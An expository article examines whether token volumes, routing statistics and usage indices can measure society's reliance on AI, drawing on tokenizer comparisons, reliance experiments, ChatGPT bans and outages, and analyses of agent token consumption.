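# Token Volumes and Inference Usage Data as Indicators of Societal Reliance on AI

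## Tokens, inference and why usage is read as a sign of reliance

Token volume is the number of tokens that an AI model, product, company or country processes in a stated period. A token is the unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes, and in English text it is about three-quarters of a word. Companies that run AI models announce their token volumes, some governments publish national totals, and services that route requests among models release statistics on their own traffic. Researchers also classify records of real use to learn what people ask AI to do. Economists and journalists have begun to treat such figures as a measure of AI's place in the economy. From there, it is easy to read them as a sign of reliance, meaning that people act on what models produce or arrange their work on the assumption that a model will do some of it. Whether the figures support that interpretation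 depends first on what they count and who can count it.

### Tokens and inference

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They do not work on letters or words directly. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) uses the sentence "tiktoken is great!" as an example (tiktoken is the name of the company's tokenizer software). One of OpenAI's encodings splits it into six tokens:

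t / ik / token / is / great / !

The space before a word usually belongs to that word's token. The encoding for GPT-4o, a later model, also splits the sentence into six tokens, but in different places, giving t / ikt / oken / is / great / !. The model receives only the list 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0.

Token boundaries come from statistics, not grammar. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a large body of text, until the list of pieces reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, and rare ones several. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts the US Declaration of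 Independence at 1,695 tokens.

Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. The model takes in the tokens of the request, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that generating one token takes on the order of 10^12 arithmetic operations. Training happens before inference. The developer runs text, often trillions of tokens of it, through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The paper describes training as a one-time burst that may consume tens of gigawatt-hours over weeks or months, and inference as a steady flow of queries that each use a fraction of a watt-hour. Token volume counts only the tokens processed during inference, not those used in training.

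Much business use of models goes through an API, or application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. A travel company's software might send a customer's question to a model this way and display the reply on the company's site. OpenAI reports how many tokens each request used along with the reply, and keeps a running record in a dashboard. It bills by the same count, at prices that can differ between input, output and cached tokens.

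### The chain from developer to end user

Several organisations usually stand between the company that trains a model and the person who gets an answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a developer creates and trains the model, and a deployer adapts it for a particular use, typically on a cloud company's machines. A user then uses the resulting product, and there may also be a recipient, who is affected by that use but has no part in it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes an ordinary customer-service chatbot, where one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and knowledge of its own business.

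"Provider" here means the company that runs the model and serves requests to it, which may be the developer or the cloud host. The European Union's AI Act instead uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for the organisation that Reed and colleagues call the user.

Whoever runs a model can count the tokens it processes. A developer that serves its own model through its own API can total every token and knows which account sent each request. If a cloud host runs the model, the host does the counting. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models from many developers on its Amazon Bedrock service. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* explains that Bedrock measures token consumption and makes the figures available to the customer, so the deployer also has a count for its own product. End users, such as a person typing into an airline's help window,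 usually see no count, and someone who receives a model's output may not know that a model was involved.

The companies with the largest token counts tend to know little about what the tokens were used for. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will actually use them, while users know their own purposes best but may not know the weaknesses. On Bedrock, for example, Amazon does not currently share customers' prompts and outputs with the companies whose models it runs, according to AWS's *Data retention*. This holds even for models such as Claude Fable 5.2, where human review of that content is a condition of access, because AWS does the reviewing itself. A developer could still learn its total token count, but the total would not show whether the tokens went into medical notes or birthday poems.

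Some developers sell access to a model only through an API, while others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. When a hospital or a hobbyist runs one of these models on their own machines, no provider counts the tokens.

### What training thresholds leave out

Usage figures appeal partly because the best-known legal threshold for AI models measures the computation used in training, not how much a model is used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of July 2026). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning, according to a summary by the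 law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A US executive order, since revoked, also used 10^26. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared that order with the EU threshold and Britain's emerging code of practice and found that none of them attaches any obligation to inference.

Such thresholds are practical because only a few laboratories carry out training runs of this size, and each run yields one number. But that number is fixed once training ends, so it does not reflect how much the model is used afterwards. A model that a few hundred researchers try for a week may have had the same training run as one that drafts letters for every tax office in a country. Inference can also use as much computing as training. At 10^12 operations per token, a model at the EU threshold reaches that point after generating ten trillion tokens.

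Critics of training-compute thresholds are often concerned with what models can do rather than how widely people use them. Ansari mainly worries that a developer can stay under a threshold in training and recover the missing performance at inference, by having the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that leaving inference out risks underestimating a model's "real-world impact", but the remedy it suggests, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, also measures capability rather than use. A mediocre model may be used more widely than a highly capable one.

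The EU rules partly address that second question. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its reach. Annex XIII of the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model, and it also lists the number of registered end-users as a criterion. Both criteria count customers, so unlike a token count, they do not distinguish a firm that opened an account and forgot about it from one that sends a million requests a day.

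### The comparison with the kilowatt-hour

Earlier in 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water," and customers buy it by the meter. In July, NPR's *Planet Money* suggested that in such a future the token could be the standard unit in which people measure and pay for AI, as the kilowatt-hour is for electricity. Michigan Public carried the piece as *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*. The research paper *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly presents the token as the successor to the kilowatt-hour of the industrial age and the network bandwidth of the information age.

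The comparison is attractive mostly because AI use is metered. Providers count tokens to bill for them, so usage data accumulate almost in real time, and nobody has to remember or estimate anything for a survey. Michigan Public's example is a working paper by the economists Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu, who used 380 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models. The traffic ran from January 2024 to April 2026 and made up around 2 percent of monthly global AI use. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one factor and examined which companies' share prices moved with it. The shares most sensitive to AI use went on to outperform the least sensitive by about 0.64 percentage points a week. This finding concerns what investors expect from AI, not who relies on it, but no survey would have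 supplied such a weekly series.

A common unit also allows total consumption to be expressed per person, which makes it easier to picture. Litowitz and colleagues borrow this method from David MacKay, whose 2009 book on energy policy converted every source and use of energy into kilowatt-hours per person per day. They take the world's consumption in mid-2024 as about a trillion tokens a day and divide it by eight billion people, which gives 125 tokens each, or roughly 94 words. The average person spoke some 16,000 words a day. Consumption has since grown far beyond that estimate, which was uncertain even then because providers disclose selectively, and some totals cover only the tokens that models generate while others cover everything they process.

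The first reason to doubt the analogy is that the amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer, whereas a kilowatt-hour is always 3.6 million joules. Roberts and colleagues ran the sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" through many tokenizers. Within Meta's Llama family alone, it came to 18 tokens for the early models, 15 for Llama 3 and 16 for Llama 4. They then compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of material. The highest and lowest token counts differed by about 20 to 50 percent for essays, code, web pages and most other kinds, and by 100 percent for emojis and strings of digits.

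The rule that a token is about three-quarters of a word also proved unreliable. On the 5,000 most common English words, the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini averaged well over 0.75 words per token, while those of DeepSeek and Mistral averaged closer to 0.6 on the 10,000 most common. For words drawn at random from a large dictionary, the ratio was only 0.35 to 0.45. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes the token as a unit for corporate emissions accounts but acknowledges that token volumes are "not fully fungible across providers".

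Token counts can shift further in other languages. In OpenAI's examples, a Japanese birthday greeting takes 14 tokens in an encoding from the GPT-3 period and 8 in GPT-4o's. At that ratio, a company that moved all its Japanese traffic from the older encoding to the newer one would use over 40 percent fewer tokens for the same text. However, tokenizers do not change with every release. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on AI software, points to an experiment by William Liu in which a set of test texts came to 44,794 tokens on each of seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 series.

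The importance of tokenizer differences depends on the comparison. Litowitz and colleagues compare their figure of a trillion tokens a day for mid-2024 with a 2025 estimate of ten to a hundred trillion. No change of tokenizer could produce an increase that large, so it reflects real growth in the amount of text and data that models process. But tokenizer differences could change the ranking of two companies whose totals are within 50 percent of each other, or distort a comparison between countries that write in different languages.

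No one measures AI use across a whole society. The available figures are of three types, each from a different kind of source. Published totals are the token volumes that companies and governments announce for themselves, such as the roughly 980 trillion a month that Google's models were processing by mid-2025. Routing statistics come from platforms like OpenRouter, which can compare rival models within its own traffic because it passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers (Aubakirova and Midha, *State of AI*, 2025). Usage-based indices, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, are statistics that researchers build by classifying records of real AI use, for example by the kind of task.

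## Use, reliance and dependence

Published totals, routing statistics and usage-based indices are all based on records of use. Use occurs whenever a model processes a request from a person or program. Reliance means that someone also acts on the output or arranges work around it. Dependence is reliance that would be hard or slow to undo if the model became unavailable. The three often occur together, but not always.

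Suppose a student asks a chatbot how to structure an essay, finds the answer dull and writes the essay her own way. She has used the model without relying on it. (If the chatbot had suggested the structure she already had in mind, even she might struggle to say whether she relied on it.)

Dependence on a model can be severe even when use is very low. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft each patient's discharge summary, and the staff who used to write them have left. Fifty summaries a day might come to 50,000 tokens, which a coding agent can use in minutes. But if the model stopped working, patients would stay in their beds waiting to be discharged.

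At a third organisation, software agents compile market reports every night, other agents summarise them, and nobody opens the summaries. The agents use an enormous number of tokens, yet no decision would change if they stopped. However, if a regulator requires the reports, the company relies on the model to produce them, even if nobody reads them.

### The argument from usage to reliance

Drawing a conclusion about society's reliance on AI from a token total requires four premises. There is a reasonable argument for each.

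1. *More tokens mean more use.* A model does not run until something sends it a request, and somebody bears the cost of every token. Nor can tokenizer changes account for the growth in totals.
2. *More use means more reliance.* Customers keep paying. A firm that ignored everything its model produced would presumably cancel, if not at once then at the next budget round. And the longer people use a model for a job, the more likely they are to reorganise the job around it or forget how they did it before.
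3. *Recorded traffic stands for all traffic.* The most capable models run in data centres, where providers meter them. Even OpenRouter, with around 2 percent of the world's traffic, sees a much larger share of AI use than an opinion poll sees of an electorate, and whatever drives use up there probably drives it up elsewhere.
4. *Totals reveal the form that reliance takes.* If tokens per user rise tenfold, people are probably not reading ten times as much. Models must be doing more of the work with nobody watching each step.

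Researchers have tested directly whether people who use AI models also rely on them, by observing what people do with a model's advice and what they do when the model is no longer available.

### How psychologists measure reliance

Psychologists have long studied how people take advice from one another. They usually use the judge-advisor framework, in which a participant (the "judge") receives a recommendation and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how AI researchers have adopted this method and its measures. Typically, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again.

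One measure of reliance is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions in which people switched to the system's answer, divided by the number in which they first disagreed with it. The paper separately reports an agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The two can differ widely. For example, a radiologist who agrees with her software on 90 of 100 scans, and never changes her mind about the other ten, has an agreement fraction of 90 percent and a switch fraction of zero.

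*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) puts the same idea formally. The level of reliance is

γ = Pr[ a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H ]

where a is the decision, y_AI the machine's recommendation and y_H the human's own. In words, it is the probability that people choose the machine's answer, given that it differs from theirs. Where the two answers are the same, the quantity has no value at all.

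For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. But when the researchers fitted a single weight to all the personal-AI rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first estimate, they got 0.55. Measured reliance therefore depends partly on the averaging method, even when the first and final estimates are both known.

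None of these numbers separates appropriate reliance from inappropriate reliance, because that also requires knowing whether the AI or the user was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was correct on 75 percent of trials and participants overrode it on 30.5 percent. They rejected about 28 percent of its correct advice (20.8 percent of all trials) and 39 percent of its wrong advice (9.7 percent of all trials). Showing participants more detail and explanations did not make them better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The share of appropriate responses rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, but only because participants followed the AI more often and it was usually right.

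A 2026 paper by Shaw and Nave most clearly separates use from reliance. In its first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one. Participants consulted it on 54.4 percent of the trials where it was right and 52.8 percent of those where it was wrong, so a log would show almost equal use. After consulting it, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and faulty advice 79.8 percent of the time.

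That last figure probably exaggerates reliance, since many people choose the tempting wrong answer even without the chatbot. Accuracy is a clearer guide to reliance. Participants got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right without the chatbot, 71.0 percent with it when it was accurate, and 31.5 percent with it when it was faulty.

This gives some support for reading use as reliance, because most consultations ended with the person adopting the answer. But the adoption rate can change with the circumstances. In a third experiment, with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. With the bonus and feedback, the share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Converting a count of requests into an amount of reliance would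 therefore require knowing the adoption rate for each kind of user and task.

A provider's usage log records the request, the reply, the time, the account and the number of tokens. It usually lacks what the person would have answered alone, what they did afterwards and whether the advice was correct. Some products record more of this, such as code editors that log whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. But acceptance is closer to the agreement fraction than to the switch fraction, because the programmer may have been about to type the same line. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the laboratory measures, notes that researchers have done little to establish whether those measures are valid across different domains.

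### Taking the model away

Dependence concerns how people manage without a model, so removing access tests it directly. Questionnaires are a weaker test. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found that most respondents often thought about language models during work and planned to use them more. These answers are good evidence of habit, but they do not show how the engineers would manage without the models.

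*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to give up language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and others dropped them. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided the emails didn't have to be perfect. Participants had often underestimated how long their work would take without a model.

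The researchers also gave each participant a questionnaire on dependence, scored from 6 to 36. The two lightest users, at 6 to 10 uses a day, scored 25 and 26. The four heaviest, at 21 or more, scored between 16 and 26. The highest score, 30, came from someone whose use fell between these two groups. A sample of ten people picked for heavy use cannot establish whether use and dependence are correlated, but ranking them by number of requests would not have identified the most dependent person.

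Volunteer studies probably miss the people who depend on AI most. One of Oh and colleagues' participants said she would not have signed up if she had had a coding assignment that week. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reportedly failed to repeat an experiment on programmers because they did not want to work without AI, even briefly (TBS Graduates, *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*). Bans and outages also affect people who would not volunteer to stop using AI.

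The first large case was in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, from a base of 2.4 percent, and then recovered. Their total activity showed no clear change, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks and used Tor more, both of which can disguise a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky think releases dipped because programmers spent time getting around the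 ban.

Later studies of the same ban differ on who it harmed. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a second paper by the same two economists, compared a few days on either side of the ban and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and found that Italian productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and that novices gained most from access.

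Bonabi and colleagues argue that a window of a few days is too short because software development runs in longer cycles, but their own weekly estimates fit that explanation poorly. Productivity was down 7.9 percent in the first week of the ban, close to normal in the second and third, and down 7.4 percent in the fourth. An effect already present in the first week should not take months of data to detect. The safest conclusion is that losing ChatGPT in spring 2023 made Italian programmers slightly less productive.

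Investors reacted more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did around 9 percent worse during the ban than those of less exposed ones. But share prices reflect investors' guesses about future use, so the gap is weak evidence of how much work had stopped.

Outages offer many more cases, each much shorter. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) describes a study by three researchers at Singapore Management University of eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent, starting about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest news and not to place trades. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times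 of day on the previous five trading days, and found that retail trading volume was 5.6 percent lower during the outages. Neither study could observe which investors were using ChatGPT, and a 10 percent fall seems a lot to attribute to a chatbot only months after its launch.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from cryptocurrency trading. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026, and matched outages with public Ethereum blockchain records, which show when traders release new trading programs and when existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67 percent of its usual level. Over the next three days it was 82, 66 and 123 percent, leaving a net loss of about 15 percent over the four days. Arbitrage by programs already running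 stayed at 99 percent of normal during outages.

The estimates are rough. Wu's data contain only 2,892 such programs over 768 days, about four a day, and the 95 percent interval for the first-day figure runs from 0.49 to 0.92. Still, the difference between building a program and running it matters when interpreting token counts. The traders needed AI to write the programs, but a finished program trades without calling a model, because Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds and a language model takes seconds to answer. A trader could therefore earn a living from code that a model wrote last year without using any more tokens.

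### Recovery and substitution

How quickly people recover shows whether an outage destroyed work or only delayed it. The rebound Wu found on day three looks like delayed releases going out late, though the interval for that day includes no change. Some diary-keepers likewise saved up tasks until they could use ChatGPT again. Short outages may therefore understate dependence, because people who expect the service back by the afternoon can wait. They can also overstate it, because people have had no time to arrange an alternative.

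Fast recovery is also ambiguous, because users may depend little on the tool or may have regained access to it. In an earlier study that Wu cites, customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. They were heavy users with little short-term dependence. The Italian programmers also recovered within days, but some of them had probably regained access to ChatGPT through another country. National usage statistics would not have distinguished them from Italians who had stopped using it.

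Sometimes users cannot recover from losing a model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that nearly half of natural language processing papers since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. When a company retires such a model, nobody can rerun the experiments that used it, even if they took few tokens.

A firm that moves its requests to a rival within minutes when its usual provider fails depends on AI, but hardly at all on that provider. During Italy's ban, people had few alternatives. Bonabi and colleagues note that neither Google's Bard nor Anthropic's Claude was yet available there, and they found no sign that programmers had moved to GitHub's own coding assistant. By 2026 there were many alternatives, which makes outages of a single service harder to interpret. As He points out, her estimates are too low if investors switched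 to other tools, and Wu's blockchain records cannot show switching either. A better design compares outages at one provider with simultaneous outages at several, which should have a larger effect if people do switch. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that makes this comparison using stock prices.

On 3 September 2026, three of the main alternatives, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, failed at the same time. According to Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Claude had problems from 9:26 a.m. to 12:16 p.m. Eastern time, Grok from 9:30 a.m. until shortly after 1 p.m., and ChatGPT from 10:43 a.m. to 12:55 p.m. For about an hour and a half, customers of any one service could not count on the other two. Nobody has shown a common cause. Tauschek raises the possibility that customers leaving one service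 overloaded the next. If so, switching between services, which makes each customer less dependent on a single provider, helped spread the failure.

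## What a token count adds together

Inferring reliance from usage assumes that more tokens mean more use. That is safe enough as a broad statement about the past few years, but a token total doesn't show how much use has grown, because the amount of use each token represents varies widely. Asking a chatbot for a recipe may take a few hundred tokens, while asking an AI agent (a model that works in steps and calls tools) to fix a software bug can take more than a million.

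### Kinds of token

Input tokens are the ones the model reads, and output tokens are the ones it writes. The input includes the developer's instructions, any attached documents and the earlier turns of the conversation, as well as the user's question.

Much of the input is text that the model has already processed. A model keeps no memory between requests, so chat products and agents usually resend the whole conversation every time. Providers can avoid repeating the calculation through prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results the first time and reuses them later. Providers still report the cached tokens, but Anthropic and OpenAI charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price for them, according to *Agentic-imodels* (2026).

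Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The user may see only a summary, or nothing, but the reasoning still counts as output. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had eight models respond to texts in Bangla with emojis. Grok 4 Fast averaged 295 output tokens and 2.6 emojis per text, or about 113 tokens per emoji. The other seven used between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji.

Token counts also include images. A separate network, the encoder, converts a picture into "visual tokens", which the model processes like text. No words-per-token rule applies to these tokens, and a published total may not show how many it includes. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* notes that Google's figure probably includes image, audio and video processing but does not list them separately.

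A plain total counts all these tokens equally, although their costs differ widely. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. The service used 15.1 billion tokens, priced at about $224, on the problems it solved. Cached context made up 96.9 percent of those tokens but 19.6 percent of the cost, while reasoning made up 1.3 percent of the tokens and 51.3 percent of the cost.

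### The same text, counted differently

Newer models have widened the gap between tokenizers beyond the 20 to 50 percent that Roberts and colleagues found on ordinary text. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran about 2,000 sentences of English news through seven tokenizers. The tokenizer shared by Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models produced 84,000 tokens, while the other six produced 52,000 to 54,000 each.

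A customer's token count can therefore jump when a provider changes its tokenizer. When Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the same input could produce up to 35 percent more tokens. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, measured the effect on OpenRouter customers who switched from Opus 4.6. For every request, OpenRouter records the provider's count and also makes its own, using a method that never changes. The ratio of the provider's count to OpenRouter's rose by 32 to 45 percent, so a customer who sent the same text before and after the switch would appear to have increased its use of AI by about that much.

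OpenRouter's own count has a different flaw, which is that it counts every four basic Latin letters, digits or punctuation marks as one token but every other character as one token each. One Hindi character therefore counts as much as four English letters.

Ordinary tokenizers also use more tokens for some languages than for others, and the difference depends on the model. Serval found that French takes 31 to 58 percent more tokens than English for the same content. Hindi takes 1.34 times as many as English on Google's Gemma 3 and 4.56 times as many on Alibaba's Qwen3.

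### Users, tasks and tokens per task

Over time, a larger source of error than the tokenizer is the number of tokens that a model spends on each piece of work. Any total breaks down as follows:

token volume = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

This is true by definition, provided that all the terms cover the same period. Only the first two terms describe how much people use AI. Suppose a company's token volume rises 6.7-fold in a year and tokens per task triple. The number of tasks has then risen by a factor of 6.7 / 3, or about 2.2. If the number of users also doubled, each user brings only about 12 percent more tasks. Token volume would have risen by the same amount if tokens per task had stayed constant and people had brought 6.7 times as many tasks.

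Tokens per task jumped when reasoning models came into wide use in 2025. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Google's monthly total more than doubled between May and June of that year. At 17 times the tokens, moving one request in sixteen to the new model would double a total with no new users or requests. Everyday questions may need less reasoning than the analysis implies, and nobody outside Google knows how many requests moved. Use may still have grown, but the doubling in tokens is very weak evidence that use doubled.

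### How an agent reaches a million tokens

Agents raise tokens per task much further, because they reread their own history at every step. Imagine one that takes 40 steps to fix a bug. It starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and background. At each step it reads everything so far and writes 500 tokens, perhaps some reasoning and a command to open a file. The software then adds 1,000 tokens of results, so the context, meaning all the text in front of the model, grows by 1,500 tokens per step. The agent reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 6,500 at the second and 63,500 at the fortieth. Altogether:

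input = 40 × 5,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 200,000 + 1,170,000 = 1,370,000

output = 40 × 500 = 20,000

The 1.37 million input tokens contain only 63,500 tokens of distinct text, which the model reads about 22 times on average. This text includes the model's own commands, each of which counts once as output and again as input at every later step. The total also grows much faster than the number of steps, so an agent that took 80 steps instead of 40 would read 5.14 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

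Caching makes the rereading cheaper but doesn't remove it from the count. In the example, 1,306,500 of the input tokens would come from the cache. A provider would report 1.39 million tokens for the job if it included them and 83,500 if it didn't. If cached tokens were billed at a tenth of the normal price, the input bill would fall by 86 percent, ignoring any storage charge. At one company that ran coding agents on Claude, caching cut the cost by 88.6 percent, according to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026).

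Trimming the context reduces the count. If the agent kept only its starting instructions and what the last ten steps added, it would never read more than 20,000 tokens at once, and its input would come to 717,500 tokens, a little over half the total without trimming. It would still fix the same bug, as long as it did not need the text it dropped.

Real agents behave much like the imaginary one. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 752 tasks used 993 million tokens, or 1.3 million each on average. Cache reads made up 94.8 percent of the total and output less than 0.4 percent. The engineer often gave the agent several tasks in one session, and the amount it reread per response grew about fivefold over a session. A task's token count therefore depended heavily on what the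 engineer had asked for earlier in the session. In tasks labelled "understand", the agent usually used no tools, yet the median was 182,000 tokens.

The same records show that a customer's log and a provider's meter can show different token counts. When the main agent handed a subtask to a second agent, the session log recorded only the second agent's last call and so missed about nine-tenths of the tokens.

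The number of tokens needed for the same work varies widely, even within a fixed set of tasks. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. The average problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. When a model repeated the same problem, its longest run typically used twice as many tokens as its shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The longer runs were not clearly more successful, and in them the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often. Token use also matched difficulty only loosely. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

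The differences are visible across a whole platform too. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, report a classification of about 0.1 percent of OpenRouter's requests from June to October 2026:

| Type of request | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Average tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, such as running a workflow | 13.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 48,282 |
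| Coding | 10.8% | 33.2% | 27.1% | 61,007 |
| Data extraction and transformation | 18.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 6,783 |
| Other | 56.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 9,477 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19,838 |

These averages probably understate the gap in token use between tasks, because a request is often just one step of a task. The imaginary bug fix averages about 35,000 tokens per request, less than the agent requests in the table, but takes 40 requests, while a translation of about 2,000 tokens may need only one.

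### When the count falls and use grows

Token totals can also understate growth. Summerville found that Opus 4.7 wrote 62 percent less than Opus 4.6 on short prompts, measured in a token unit that OpenRouter keeps constant. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The gap persisted on the problems that every model solved. A company could therefore switch from one of those models to GPT-5, have the same bugs fixed and appear to be using AI less. If it also doubled the number of jobs it gave to agents and used 60 percent fewer tokens per job, its total would fall by 20 percent.

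So far the savings have been much smaller than the increases from reasoning and agents, which suggests that rising totals have mostly exaggerated the growth in use. That could reverse once most work has moved to agents and companies focus on making them cheaper. A flat total would then be poor evidence that use had stopped growing.

### Other units

Counting only output tokens excludes the context an agent rereads at each step. The 40-step bug fix comes to 20,000 tokens regardless of whether the agent trims its context or how the provider treats its cache. But the count still includes hidden reasoning, and it includes very little of the work when a task consists of reading. For example, a model that reads a 300-page contract and answers "no" outputs only a token or two.

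The number of requests does not depend on the tokenizer or the length of the context. On OpenRouter, agent and coding tasks make up 24.5 percent of requests but 66.5 percent of tokens, so their apparent share of use depends on the unit. The largest single type of request is classification and tagging, at 26.5 percent. A request count treats labeling one email as equal to one step in building a program, and it rises when an agent splits a job into smaller steps.

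Active user counts show how widely people have adopted AI, but not how intensively they use it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined monthly users, tokens and business spending into one usage index, and noted that the user figures for ChatGPT and Gemini miss business use almost entirely. The engineer in Vartziotis and colleagues' study counts as one user but consumed about 14 million tokens a day, more than 100,000 times Litowitz and colleagues' estimate for the average person in mid-2024.

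Spending gives cached tokens a low weight and reasoning tokens a high one, and it shows that somebody thought the output worth paying for. Of the units that companies already record, it is the most closely connected to reliance. But prices vary for reasons unrelated to use. In the OpenRouter sample, open-weight models accounted for 69.4 percent of tokens and 24.5 percent of spending. Falling prices hide growth in use, and spending data exclude free chatbots. Trout and colleagues note that business spending on APIs also excludes models that companies run in-house.

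A unit of computing work would avoid depending on prices, and Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, propose one. It weights each request by the computation it would need under standard conditions. They also prove that no such unit can match the actual cost exactly. A provider generates answers to many requests side by side, and at each step the chip reads the model's parameters once for the whole group. The resources behind one output token are therefore

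W / n + K

where W is the size of the parameters, n the number of requests in the group and K the size of that request's own stored context. The same request uses more resources alone than in a group of 32, so a meter that always gives it the same value must be wrong in at least one case. In their simulations, billing by plain token counts mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36, and the new unit reduced this to 2.39. That would make for fairer bills. As a measure of use it has the same fault as the token, because an agent that wanders through the same files twice does more computing.

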